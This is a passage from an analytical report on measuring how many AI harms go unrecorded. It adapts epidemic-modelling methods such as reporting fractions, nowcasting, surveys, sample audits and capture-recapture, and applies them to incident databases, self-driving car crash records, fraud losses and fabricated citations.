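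Coverage has changed this quickly in real outbreaks. *Characterizing the dynamics underlying global spread of epidemics* (Wang and Wu, 2018) estimates that the record included 18% of Ebola cases around Monrovia, the capital of Liberia, by 6 July 2014, and 30% by 17 August, after new treatment units had opened. At that pace coverage doubles every 57 days, although the intervals around these estimates (7–33% and 15–48%) overlap a lot. In Sierra Leone, *Unreported cases in the 2014-2016 Ebola epidemic* found that reporting improved at different speeds in different districts. Correcting for this changed some estimates of how fast the disease was spreading, particularly outside the capital.

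Estimates from the first two weeks of New York's COVID-19 outbreak had a similar problem. *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models* (2021) found that the estimated transmission and recovery rates depended heavily on the assumed reporting rate, which was probably changing as the city tested more people. Liu and colleagues leave a changing f to future work. Trejo and Hengartner let theirs change every 90 days, but found that making it more flexible worsened their estimates of transmission.

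The share of AI incidents that get reported also changes over time. By Mengesha and colleagues' rough estimates, the number of database entries per million harmful chatbot conversations about suicide tripled between 2024 and 2025. At that rate, coverage doubles about every seven and a half months, so a harm that is not growing would look like a slow epidemic.

### How the forecasts turned out

In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, 2014), which projected cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone and included a correction for unreported cases. The correction was based on hospital beds. A compartmental model used the reported cases to predict how many beds Ebola patients would occupy on 28 August. Experts in the field estimated that the actual number was about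 2.5 times the prediction, so the modellers multiplied reported cases by 2.5, which is equivalent to f = 0.4.

They projected that, if nothing changed, the two countries would have 550,000 reported cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million cases after correcting for underreporting. The whole epidemic, which also included Guinea and ran into 2016, had about 28,600 reported cases.

The CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015) describes the September figures as what could happen if nothing were done to slow the disease, and the original paper said that the higher projections would become very unlikely as aid arrived. The paper also included a scenario in which 70% of patients were in treatment units or otherwise isolated by late December and the epidemic was nearly over by 20 January. Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues (2016) argue in *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response* that the projections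 helped bring about the response that kept them from coming true. This seems fair, but a planner in September still had a single model that projected either half a million reported cases or an epidemic that was almost over.

The correction factor was probably not the main problem with the CDC's projection. Wang and Wu's estimate of 30% for the Monrovia area in mid-August has an interval that includes 40%, and a separate study of patient records, which they cite, put the figure at 34%. The CDC therefore had a reasonable value of f from outside the case counts, but its headline projection was still about nineteen times the reported total. The correction multiplied the projection by 2.5, a much smaller change than the difference between projections with and without intervention.

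Improving coverage may have added to the error. The CDC had reported that cases in Liberia were doubling every 15 to 20 days. If coverage across the country was improving as fast as it was around Monrovia, actual cases were doubling only every 20 to 31 days. Meltzer and colleagues did warn that their correction factor could change substantially over time, and that it might be wiser to project no more than about three months ahead.

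When tested on data from the two weeks after the fit, the model came within 9% of the reported totals in both countries. But the test compared projected reports with actual reports, so the result would have been the same whether the true correction for unreported cases was 1 or 10. Similarly, an accurate short-range forecast of reports to an AI incident database would not show how many cases are missing from it.

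Most other Ebola forecasts were also too high. *Inference and Forecast of the Current West African Ebola Outbreak* reports that its model overestimated Liberia's reported cases for six consecutive weeks, even in a scenario that assumed transmission would fall. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* (Chretien and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 66 modelling studies and found that most forecasts predicted many more cases than occurred. It also found that estimates of R0 from cumulative counts had intervals about 85% narrower than estimates from weekly or similar counts. Much of that precision is probably false, because each cumulative total includes all the previous ones. An error in one week carries over into every later week, and a fit that assumes the totals are independent uses the same evidence many times. Liu and colleagues also fit their exponential curve to cumulative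 reports.

In *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) asked whether a model could predict that an epidemic would peak, using data from before the peak. Their model of COVID-19 in Spain adds a compartment for susceptible people in lockdown, who cannot be infected. People enter lockdown at a daily rate q and leave it at a rate p, so the share outside lockdown eventually settles at p/(p + q). The lockdown stops the epidemic only if R0 × p/(p + q) is below 1. Otherwise, growth slows while people are entering lockdown and then continues exponentially at a lower rate. Growth slows in both cases, so a slowdown does not show that a peak is near.

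With Spanish data up to 29 March 2020, the fit gave a 26% chance that the existing measures would produce a peak. Active cases peaked around 18 April, but Spain had closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, so the peak does not show that the 26% was wrong. Even two weeks into a strict lockdown, the curve provided little information about the epidemic's course.

Castro and colleagues then repeated the exercise with artificial data from their own model, with no noise and nothing missing. The range of possible futures was still very wide, because small differences in the fitted parameters, all compatible with the data so far, lead to predictions that diverge exponentially. Their model also assumes that diagnosed cases are a constant share of all infections, so an unknown or changing f would add to the uncertainty.

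Even after the peak, it was hard to predict when the epidemic would end. With data up to 9 May, the forecast for when active cases would fall below 1,000 was spread over about three months, centred on the end of October. Castro and colleagues' model allows long plateaus, unlike Liu and colleagues' formula, and Spain was in a long plateau by July.

### What travel data added

The best case for inferring hidden infections from a model comes from *Substantial undocumented infection facilitates the rapid dissemination of novel coronavirus (SARS-CoV-2)* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2020). The paper estimated that China documented only 14% (interval 10% to 18%) of its infections between 10 and 23 January 2020. The other 86%, which include both unreported and unnoticed cases, were about half as contagious per person but so numerous that they caused 79% of the documented cases.

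Li and colleagues could estimate the number of hidden infections because they had case reports from many cities. They modelled 375 Chinese cities and used location data from the technology company Tencent to estimate how many people travelled between each pair of cities every day. In a single city, many hidden infections that each spread a little can produce the same reports as a few that each spread a lot. But people with hidden infections also travel and start outbreaks elsewhere. Any estimate of hidden infections in Wuhan therefore has to fit the timing and number of cases in hundreds of other cities, given how many people travelled between cities.

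In tests on simulated outbreaks with known parameters, the method recovered all six, including the share of infections that were documented. The infection rate among foreigners evacuated from Wuhan, which does not depend on Chinese case reports, also supported the estimate.

Wang and Wu's Ebola study shows the logic in a simpler form. The number of infected people who fly out of a city depends on how many infected people live there. Suppose one resident in 20,000 flies to a certain country each day, and that country detects one infected arrival every ten days. The city then has about 2,000 infectious residents (0.1 × 20,000), regardless of how many its hospitals have reported. Only two known cases left the Monrovia area by air in the study period, one to Lagos in July and one to Dallas in September, which helps explain why the study's intervals for f are so wide.

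Even with travel data, the estimate of new infections in China during those two weeks was imprecise. Li and colleagues put the number at 16,829, with an interval from 3,797 to 30,271, an eightfold range. Dividing the 801 documented cases by 0.14 gives only about 5,700, but this is not the total, because confirming a case took about nine days from the time the person became infectious, and many infections from those two weeks had not yet been recorded.

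The documented share also changed abruptly. Li and colleagues estimate it at 65% for the days after 23 January, when China restricted travel and made rapid tests more available, though they advise caution because people's behaviour and the control measures were changing fast. Liu and colleagues' exponential phase for China runs from 20 to 30 January, which includes this change. If the documented share rose at a steady rate from 14% to 65% over those ten days, that alone would have made reports grow at 0.15 a day. Only 0.10 of the fitted 0.25 would then have come from the spread of the disease, and cases would have been doubling every seven days instead of every three.

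AI misuse has no obvious equivalent of the Tencent data. The counterpart of an infected traveller would be someone who learned a technique on one forum, or in one country, and began using it in another. Incident databases describe the victim, the harm and the AI system but seldom record where the offender learned the method, and I know of no daily count of people moving between such groups. Li and colleagues also assume that, at any given time, the same share of infections is documented in all 375 cities. A uniform share would be a poor assumption for AI incidents, because one editor searching the Kosovan press can add more than a dozen entries in a quarter.

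The CDC's bed count is easier to imitate. Ebola patients filled beds even when their cases were missing from the official count. Similarly, victims of a voice-cloning scam may call their bank even if no journalist hears about it. If a bank knew what share of victims call, and could tell voice-cloning scams from ordinary fraud, it could estimate the total from its call log without an epidemic model.

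## What incident databases miss: a test on self-driving cars

Self-driving cars, unlike voice-cloning scams, have an official list of cases to compare with the news. Until new rules took effect in April 2026, companies that tested these cars in California had ten days to report any collision that caused property damage, injury or death. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles had received 915 such reports by 9 January 2026 (California DMV, 2026). The companies also report how many miles their cars drive. Abraham and colleagues used these records to test how much an analyst could learn from the AI Incident Database (AIID) alone.

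### Turning news counts into phases

They took 75 self-driving incidents from AIID, dated between July 2014 and February 2025, and ran them through a statistical pipeline with four steps.

The pipeline starts by correcting for late reports. The mean delay is 170 days, but the paper's fitted delay curve has a median of only 17 days, because a few very late reports pull up the mean. On that curve, about 59% of cases surface within 30 days. If the database holds three incidents from 30 days ago, the estimated final count is 3 / 0.59, or about five. The correction changes only the last six months of the series.

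The second step is to divide by exposure, which for cars means miles driven. The third uses Google search data to remove any part of a rise that reflects only public attention. Abraham and colleagues skipped this step for cars, arguing that bursts of coverage after a fatal crash are too short to bias the record.

The last step is to look for regimes, which are stretches of time when incidents behave in a consistent way. One method splits the series wherever the average shifts, with a penalty for each extra split so that it ignores small blips. Another assumes that a hidden state lies behind each month's count and tries to infer it. The second method failed on the self-driving car data. Monthly counts never went above four, so the model gave each distinct count its own state.

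The aim is to place each month in one of six phases, which Abraham and colleagues adapted from public health.

| Phase | Meaning | Rule for a month's count |
|---|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | nobody has recorded a case | zero |
| Rare occurrence | scattered cases, no sustained growth yet | low and rising |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | cases grow faster than use | rising |
| Endemic, unmitigated | cases hold steady at a high level | high, not rising |
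| Endemic, mitigated | cases continue, but less often and less severely | middling, not rising |
| Rare, mitigated | controls work and cases are few | low, not rising |

The phases have sensible meanings, but the rules for detecting them are crude. "Low" and "high" are relative to the long-run average, which for cars is about 0.6 incidents a month, so a month with one incident is already above average and the two "rare" phases never occur. One incident is a little under half a standard deviation above the average. The paper's stated cut-off for "high" is 0.3 standard deviations, which would make all 26 of the steady one-incident months "unmitigated", but its published totals match a cut-off of 0.5, which makes those months "mitigated". Neither label shows whether anyone had brought the risk under control.

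### The comparison with California's reports

Abraham and colleagues compared the two records over what they describe as 85 overlapping months from January 2019. AIID lists between 0 and 4 incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly counts is 0.123. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for slow reporting raises the correlation to at most 0.199, which is still not statistically significant.

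The phases agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, a measure that is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is (15.3 − 9.7) / (100 − 9.7) = 0.062. The database also recovered only two of the five regime changes in the state's data.

| Regime change | In the state's reports | In AIID |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | yes | no |
| February 2021 | yes | yes |
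| December 2021 | yes | no |
| October 2022 | no | yes |
| August 2023 | yes | no |
| November 2024 | yes | yes |

AIID's correlation with the state's list is low partly because AIID recorded so few collisions. From mid-2019 to the end of 2025, the state's list averages about 9.5 collisions a month, with a standard deviation of 4.7. Suppose AIID had recorded a random 8% of them, roughly the ratio between the two counts, and nothing else. Its monthly counts would have had a standard deviation of about 0.92, mostly from chance, and the expected correlation would have been 0.08 × 4.7 / 0.92, or about 0.4. AIID's actual correlation of 0.123 is lower than a random sample's would be, but it should be compared with 0.4 rather than 1, because a record with less than one case a month cannot follow monthly changes closely.

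The phase agreement is also low partly because AIID has no incidents in 46 of the 85 months. The paper never places the state's data in the "no evidenced occurrence" phase, even though the state's list is empty for April 2020, November 2020 and December 2023, so the two could not agree in any of those 46 months. The other 39 months are a fairer comparison, but the database still does badly in them. The phases matched 13 times, against about 8 expected by chance.

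Some of the 46 empty months may not be real gaps in the database's coverage. In the paper, the overlap ends in February 2025, but January 2019 to February 2025 is 74 months, not 85. A period of 85 months would end in January 2026, and the paper's total of 793 state reports fits only this longer period. If the state's series did run that long, its last eleven months of collisions were compared with a database series that had already stopped.

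### Do the two lists count the same thing?

Unless both records are meant to count the same cases, a weak correlation between them doesn't show that the database misses any. The 75 AIID incidents include crashes of Tesla cars whose drivers were supposed to be supervising, the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in Arizona, allegations that Tesla misrepresented its software, and a 2017 case about the navigation app Waze during a wildfire. None of these belongs on a list of collisions by self-driving test cars in California.

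Meanwhile, the state counts many events that no newspaper would cover. Alam, Zhang and colleagues analysed 970 California reports in *Collision patterns and reporting blind spots* and found that 27.4% were rear-end crashes involving a stopped self-driving car. The AI system may have done nothing wrong in many of these crashes, so an editor could reasonably leave them out of a database of AI harm.

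The crash rate shows how low the state's reporting threshold is. CollisionWeek's *California Reported Total Autonomous Test Vehicle Mileage Down by Half* (2025) gives nearly 4.5 million test miles for the year to November 2024. The state's list has about 90 collisions for that year, or about 20 per million miles. Human drivers in the United States have about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. Much of that gap probably comes from scrapes that a human driver would never report. To filter these out, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a comparison of automated cars with human drivers, codes each crash by whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Signs of this include an inflated airbag or a car too damaged to drive. Abraham and colleagues applied no such filter.

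The state's list also has gaps. On 2 October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet, which led the company to suspend operations. AIID has an entry for the crash, but the state's list has no Cruise collision for that date, though it has them for 6 and 27 October. It also has no Waymo collision for 16 February 2025, when two Waymo robotaxis allegedly contributed to a crash that injured a San Francisco cyclist. Both crashes are probably missing because the reporting rule covered companies' testing but not cars in commercial service. AIID was also slow to add the cyclist's case, which Atherton lists among the entries added between May and July 2026, at least 14 months after the crash.

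This makes it hard to get a reporting fraction from the study. For December 2020 to November 2024, AIID has 39 self-driving incidents and the state's list has roughly 490 collisions. Dividing the first number by the second gives about 8%, but the 39 include events the state would never count, and the 490 leave out some of the most serious crashes. To estimate f, someone would have to choose a definition, such as crashes in California that injured somebody, and then match the two lists crash by crash.

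A better test may soon be possible. Under California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), companies have had to report collisions and miles for commercial cars as well as test cars since 28 April 2026. Collision counts from before and after the change won't be directly comparable, so the new rule alone may explain a jump in reported collisions in mid-2026.

### What the miles show

The mileage data cover December 2020 to November 2024, when test cars drove 23.4 million miles in California. With 39 incidents, the rate was 1.67 per million miles. The number of incidents stayed roughly flat over those four years, while the rate fell by 0.023 per million miles each month. At that pace, the rate would have fallen from about 2.2 to 1.1 over the whole period.

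The estimate is too noisy to establish that the rate halved. If the true rate had not changed, a trend at least this strong would still appear about 27% of the time. The estimate also divides incidents from several states by miles driven in California alone.

Abraham and colleagues go slightly further than the data when they infer that growing deployment, and not growing danger, drives the incident count. The count did not grow in those four years, and test mileage fell by more than half in the last of them. Mileage then recovered to more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV (2026). These figures cover only cars with testing permits, so a company that moves its fleet into commercial service appears in them to have stopped driving. If commercial miles were growing, as seems likely, the true incident rate per mile fell faster than the study estimates.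 The data do support the weaker claim that risk per mile shows no sign of rising.

Even the direction of the raw trend depends on the method. Over the full series from 2014, a straight-line fit shows no significant trend, but a regression designed for counts shows incidents rising by 44% every 37 months. When Abraham and colleagues dated incidents by news report instead of by the day they happened, the trend was downward.

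### Reading the stories instead

Abraham and colleagues argue that people who know an industry can find turning points in AIID that the statistics miss. They tried this themselves, setting aside the Tesla cases and concentrating on California. They assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so the number of crashes depends mostly on how much the cars drive. Then they read the reports for signs that a company had started, expanded or stopped.

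This gave them three dates. In February 2016 a Waymo car collided with a bus, the first recorded crash. In June 2022 a Cruise crash showed that a second company was expanding in the state, and in October 2023 Cruise withdrew. Abraham and colleagues say that two of these events match two of the most important regime changes in the state's reports.

The dates match only loosely. June 2022 is six months after the nearest change in the state's data, and October 2023 is two months after. The state's series has five changes in about seven years, so a date picked at random has roughly a 70% chance of falling within six months of one. The readers also missed the changes of February 2021 and November 2024, which the algorithm found in the same database. They had written the paper themselves and also ran the comparison with the state's reports. A convincing test would need outside experts who had never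 seen those reports.

The Cruise case still shows the value of reading the articles as well as counting them. In the six months after the company suspended operations, incidents in AIID rose by 0.37 standard deviations, while Cruise collisions in the state's reports dropped from between six and eight a month to almost none. The paper attributes the rise in AIID to a spike in coverage, which also undercuts the decision to skip the media adjustment. But anyone who read the articles would have known that the cars were off the road. News stories can therefore supply N, the start date of countermeasures in the epidemic model, even when the number of stories is misleading.

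### A forecast of the record itself

Some forecasters project the database count directly, without estimating hidden cases. In January 2026, a team from an AI forecasting hackathon projected that AIID would record 6 to 11 times as many incidents a year by 2030.

The team used Poisson regression, a standard method for counts of independent events. It assumes that the expected count is multiplied by the same factor each year:

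expected count in year t = exp(a + b t)

The team let the growth rate change in 2021, when recorded incidents began to climb faster, and gave recent years more weight. A second model divided each year's total among seven kinds of risk. The central projection rises from 302 incidents in 2025 to 1,902 in 2030, or about 44% a year. Simulations gave a 90% interval of roughly 1,250 to 2,500 for 2030.

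The headline range compares that interval with 215 incidents, the 2024 total in the team's table. The increase is about 4 to 8 times if measured from the 302 incidents projected for 2025.

To check the method, the team forecast each of three past years using only data from earlier years. The naive alternative was a three-year average scaled up by recent growth.

| Year | Forecast | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
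| 2022 | 91 | 98 |
| 2023 | 120 | 149 |
| 2024 | 204 | 215 |

The model's average error was 15.7 incidents, compared with 26.4 for the naive method. But the naive method was closer in both 2022 and 2023, and the model had the lower average error because it did far better in 2024. The team also decided where the growth rate should change after seeing the surge that began in 2021, which a forecaster at the end of 2021 could not have done.

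The backtest only tested forecasts one year ahead, so it provides little evidence about 2030. It also can't confirm the 90% interval, because the team adjusted the width of its intervals until all three past years fell inside them. Even without that adjustment, three years would be too few, since intervals that were right only 60% of the time would contain all three results about one time in five.

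The forecast has been too low so far, if anything. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, counts 362 AIID incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. The team had projected growth of 40%. The two sources disagree about the 2024 total, and Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) explains that the database keeps revising its totals for past years. The central projection for 2026 is 438. The database added 336 entries between 1 February and 21 September, a pace of about 530 a year, though many concern events from earlier years.

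Even if the forecast is accurate, we could therefore learn little from it about harm. The team says the forecast projects recorded incidents and assumes that reporting stays stable. The regression cannot separate exposure, harm per unit of exposure and f. If new reporting laws doubled f, the number of recorded incidents would double with no change in the number of people harmed.

The model also cannot project the end of a wave. Its rules prevent the total from falling in the first forecast year and every category from falling after that. Malicious use, for example, goes from 83 incidents in 2024 to an estimated 76 in 2025, then rises to 691 by 2030. Neither the projections nor their interval allows for a successful countermeasure against voice cloning or deepfake fraud.

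The record's growth also depends on its editors, who would have to add more than five incidents a day to reach 1,902 a year.

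## Estimating unrecorded cases from surveys, samples and overlapping lists

A database's incident count can rise because coverage improves or because harm increases, so a forecaster must estimate the reporting fraction f from another source. The right source depends on whether the missing cases will be reported late, were noticed but not reported, or were never noticed.

### Late reports

Statisticians call Abraham and colleagues' correction for late crash reports nowcasting. Its general form is

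estimated cases = cases recorded so far / F(a)

where a is the time since the cases happened and F(a) is the share of reports that arrive within that time, 0.59 at 30 days for self-driving cars. Suppose a database has eight entries on a voice-cloning scam from 30 days ago, and that reports of scams arrive as fast as reports of crashes. The estimate is 8 / 0.59, or about 14 entries in the end. Luck affects how many reports surface early, so eight entries are compatible with a final count anywhere from 9 to 21.

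The estimate is least reliable for the newest cases, which matter most for spotting a turning point. If only a tenth of reports arrive within three days, each early report counts as ten cases, and a day with no reports yet counts as zero, however many cases it had.

The delay curve can also be wrong. Every known delay among last month's cases is shorter than a month, so averaging the known delays makes reporting look faster than it is. Using only older cases fixes this, but then the curve describes how editors worked a year or two ago. If they have since sped up and 80% of reports now arrive within 30 days, eight entries imply ten cases, and the old curve overstates the total by more than a third. A curve built on two years of data also could not have allowed for the Kansas police lieutenant's case, which took nearly four years to reach AIID.

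Even a perfect nowcast estimates only the cases that will eventually reach the database. The 14 in the example is a forecast of database entries, so it leaves out every victim whose case no journalist hears about.

### Asking the victims

A survey can reach people who never told an authority. Researchers ask a random sample whether the harm happened to them and scale up the answer:

total = population × share of the sample that experienced the harm

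The UN children's agency UNICEF, the child-protection network ECPAT and the police organisation INTERPOL estimated how many children were victims of sexual deepfakes. UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) puts the number at 1.2 million or more in 11 countries over the past year.

The figure of 1.2 million children is a projection from interviews with about 11,000. In each country, UNICEF and the polling company Ipsos interviewed about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17, along with 1,000 parents or caregivers. They then weighted each country's rate by its population and its share of children online. In some countries, 1 in 25 children said that someone had turned their pictures into sexually explicit deepfakes. If that was the highest rate in any country, at most about 440 of the children interviewed reported this.

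UNICEF's statement gives no margin of error, but the sample size sets a minimum for it. In a sample of 1,000 children, a rate of 4% means 40 children, with a 95% margin of about 1.2 percentage points either way. A rate of 1% means ten children, and the margin of 0.6 points is more than half of the estimate. Household surveys often interview several families in the same neighbourhood, which would widen these margins. The total also depends mostly on the largest countries, which had no more respondents than the small ones.

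The statement also doesn't quote the question the children answered, and for a rare harm the wording can matter more than the margin of error. Suppose 1% of children misunderstand and say yes because a friend once put their face on a cartoon. That adds ten false cases per 1,000 children, which would equal the number of real cases if the harm affects 1% of children. Other errors make the total too low, because some victims will be too ashamed to answer truthfully and some don't know that the picture exists. UNICEF's "at least" is fair if the missed cases outnumber the false ones, which seems likely but is hard to check.

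Surveys work best for common harms. If a scam has hit one adult in 10,000, a survey of 1,000 adults has a 90% chance of finding no victims. Yet finding none is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, or nearly 800,000 people in a country of 260 million adults. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and platform data for harms that are as widespread as sexual deepfakes or too private for anyone to report. A survey would usually be too small and too late to help in the first month of an incident wave.

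### What share of victims complain?

Governments already collect complaints about fraud. A cheaper method is therefore to find out what share of victims complain, and divide by it:

total = complaints / share of victims who complain

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, makes this calculation every year for money lost to fraud. According to the FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025), the share of affected people who complain comes from an earlier study of nine cases that the FTC had brought. The study used records of the people affected in those cases and checked which of them had complained. On average, 2.0% had complained in cases where the average loss was under $1,000, and 6.7% in cases where it was higher.

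The table applies those rates to the losses people of all ages reported in 2024. The FTC made the calculation twice, with different assumptions about large losses.

| Size of loss | Reported | Total if 6.7% of large losses are reported | Total if all large losses are reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $0.15 billion | $7.7 billion | $7.7 billion |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | $0.79 billion | $11.8 billion | $11.8 billion |
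| $10,000 or more | $11.8 billion | $176 billion | $11.8 billion |
| All | $12.7 billion | $196 billion | $31 billion |

The two totals differ by a factor of six, entirely because of the third row. None of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, so the FTC had no measured rate for the losses that make up 93% of the reported money. It could apply the 6.7% rate to those losses or assume that everyone who loses that much complains. If the true rate for them were 30%, the total would be about $59 billion.

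The range has since grown wider. People aged 60 and over reported losing about $3 billion in 2025, and the FTC estimates that they actually lost between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion, according to *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026). The range for 2024 was $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion, according to *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (Inland News Today, 2026). Losses above $100,000 now account for 70% of the money older people report losing, and the FTC concedes that under-reporting of high losses "is not well understood" (quoted in Novak, 2026, *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting*).

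Missing ages make estimates for older people more uncertain. According to Rijo, only about 46% of fraud reports in 2025 included the victim's age. The FTC assumes that people who leave it out are about as old as others with similar losses.

The measured rates may also be too high. Complaints help the FTC decide which companies to pursue, so people cheated by those companies probably complained more than most fraud victims. If so, both ends of the range are too low for the smaller losses. The rate can also change without any change in fraud. The FTC cites two economists who found that a redesign of its complaints website substantially increased the number of reports.

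None of this separates out scams that use AI, and the FTC's latest report has no data on them, as Novak points out. Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) estimates AI scam losses at $6.3 billion for 2025. The federation is an advocacy group that is suing Meta over scam adverts. Its estimate for all online scams is 7.1 times the $20.8 billion that people reported to the FBI, and its estimate for cryptocurrency losses is also 7.1 times the reported amount. If the federation used the same multiplier for AI, its $6.3 billion figure is based on about $0.9 billion in reported losses.

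A single multiplier is hard to defend because, in the FTC's own data, complaint rates depend on the size of the loss. A multiplier based on ordinary fraud also doesn't correct for two ways that AI fraud goes uncounted. Someone who sent money after hearing a cloned voice may complain about an ordinary impostor, which leaves the case out of the AI category, or may still believe the call was genuine and not complain at all.

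### Checking a random sample of outputs

To find cases that nobody noticed, researchers can take a random sample of an AI system's outputs and check each one:

total = number of outputs × share of the sample that is harmful

OpenAI has measured how often ChatGPT users talk about suicide, and outside researchers sampled Grok's images. Fabricated citations are easier to audit, because anyone with access to the right library can check whether a court case or research paper cited by a language model exists.

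For courts, there are only tallies of the people who got caught. The best-known is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a list by Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist in Paris, of court decisions about filings that relied on material invented by AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) counted 712 decisions on the list at the end of December 2025. By 10 October 2026 the list had tripled to 2,184 decisions, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the legal technology company Vaquill.

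A filing appears on that list only if somebody checks its citations and a judge then writes about the result. Nobody appears to have audited a random sample of court filings, so f is unknown. An audit would be laborious but possible. If 0.5% of filings contained an invented citation, checking about 4,800 random filings would measure the rate to within 0.2 percentage points.

Software could do some of the checking. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested five models on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs into which they had inserted errors. GPT-5, since superseded, did best, catching 84.4% of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that were right, was 55.0%. Together, the two figures imply that about six in ten of its flags were false alarms.

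An auditor who knows a checker's error rates can correct for them:

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose 1% of filings are bad, and a checker catches 84% of those but also flags 5% of the sound ones. It flags 5.8% of all filings, which the formula corrects to 1%. But if the false-alarm rate is really 5.5% and the auditor still uses 5%, the corrected estimate is 1.6%. When a harm is rare, the auditor has to know the false-alarm rate very precisely.

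### Audits of research papers

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) got around this problem for research papers in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint sites (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, a collection of published journal articles. For PubMed Central, they used a random 10% of papers. They searched for each cited title in two large indexes, used a language model to remove references to non-academic sources and clean up garbled titles, and looked up the rest in Google Scholar.

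Some real references fail every one of these searches, because of odd formatting or because no index lists them. That share was stable until late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, so the researchers treated it as their false-alarm rate and counted only the excess:

fabricated references = references × (unmatched share now − unmatched share before 2023)

| Source | Excess unmatched share, August 2025 | Estimated fabricated references that month |
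|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The estimate for all of 2025 is 146,932, assuming the trend up to August continued. Earlier studies tried to identify individual fakes in narrower collections and often found only tens or hundreds. Zhao and colleagues call their figure conservative because a real title with invented details would pass the check.

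The estimates could still be too high if the share of unmatched references has risen for reasons other than AI. Suppose authors now cite more blog posts and software than in 2022, and the cleaning step misses some of them. If that added 0.1 percentage points to the unmatched share, the arXiv estimate would fall by about a quarter and the PubMed Central estimate by more than a third. However, papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing also had more unmatched references, as one would expect if AI was the main cause.

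The audit also shows that ordinary checks miss most non-existent references. About 79% of those submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. Of those in bioRxiv preprints later published in journals, 85% remained after peer review.

Nobody has measured how often judges and opposing lawyers catch fake citations, or how often judges who spot one write about it, so this figure may not apply to the courts. If they also caught only 15%, Charlotin's 2,184 decisions would represent about 15,000 filings. The true number could be lower, because an opposing lawyer has a much stronger motive to check a citation than a peer reviewer does, or higher, because a judge who spots a fake may not write about it.

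An audit can also be badly wrong. In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. He rechecked after a reader's question, and the corrected version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), found 13 fabrications among 9,012 references, or 0.14%.

His software had damaged many of the references when reading them from PDF files, for example by joining an identifier to the text after it. None of the 939 citations it marked as phantoms was a fabrication. The software also extracted no references from 16 of the papers, which contained nine of the 13 real fabrications. The original audit had overstated the rate of fabricated citations more than a hundredfold.

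The new interval, 0.08% to 0.25%, is probably too narrow because it treats the references as independent. Eleven of the 13 fabrications came from just two papers, and another sample of 50 could easily have included no such papers, or several. If we count papers instead of references, four of the 50 (8%) had at least one fabrication, with an interval of about 3% to 19%. In a far larger sample, Zhao and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with fabrications spread thinly over many papers.

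### Comparing two lists

Capture-recapture estimates a total from the overlap between two incomplete lists. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, for example, ecologists catch some, tag them and put them back, then catch a second batch and see how many have tags. If half the second batch have tags, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish.

With n1 cases on the first list, n2 on the second and m on both, the share of the second list that also appears on the first is m / n2. If the second list is a fair sample of all N cases, this should equal n1 / N, the share of all cases on the first list. Rearranging gives

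N = n1 n2 / m

If two lists of 200 and 150 cases have 100 in common, the estimated total is 200 × 150 / 100 = 300. The lists contain 250 different cases between them, so about 50 are missing from both. The first list contains 67% of the estimated total and the second 50%. Chance alone could make the estimate too high or too low by about 24 cases.

The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other. Two databases built from news stories break that assumption. Suppose there are 1,000 cases, and newspapers cover 300 of them. One database picks up 200 of the covered cases and the other 150, independently, so they share about 100. The formula then gives about 300, which is the number of cases in the news. The other 700 had no chance of getting onto either list, so the estimate would be the same however many uncovered cases there were.

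The formula is likely to give even less than 300, because some stories get much more coverage than others. Suppose 100 of the covered cases are prominent and 200 are obscure, and that each database records 90% of the prominent ones and 30% of the obscure ones. Each list then has 150 cases. They share 81 prominent cases and 18 obscure ones, 99 in all, so the formula gives 150 × 150 / 99, or about 227. The prominent cases inflate the overlap, which makes the lists look more complete than they are.

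Mengesha and colleagues' search for chatbot and self-harm cases in 2025 shows the problem with real databases. After general stories, safety tests and duplicates were removed, AIID had six cases of individual people and the OECD's AIM had three. They didn't publish the overlap, but the formula would give a total of six if AIID had all three of AIM's cases, and 18 if it had only one. Both totals are far below the 4 million bad conversations they estimated for that year. Conversations and people are different units, but most of those conversations were private and had no prospect of reaching a newspaper.

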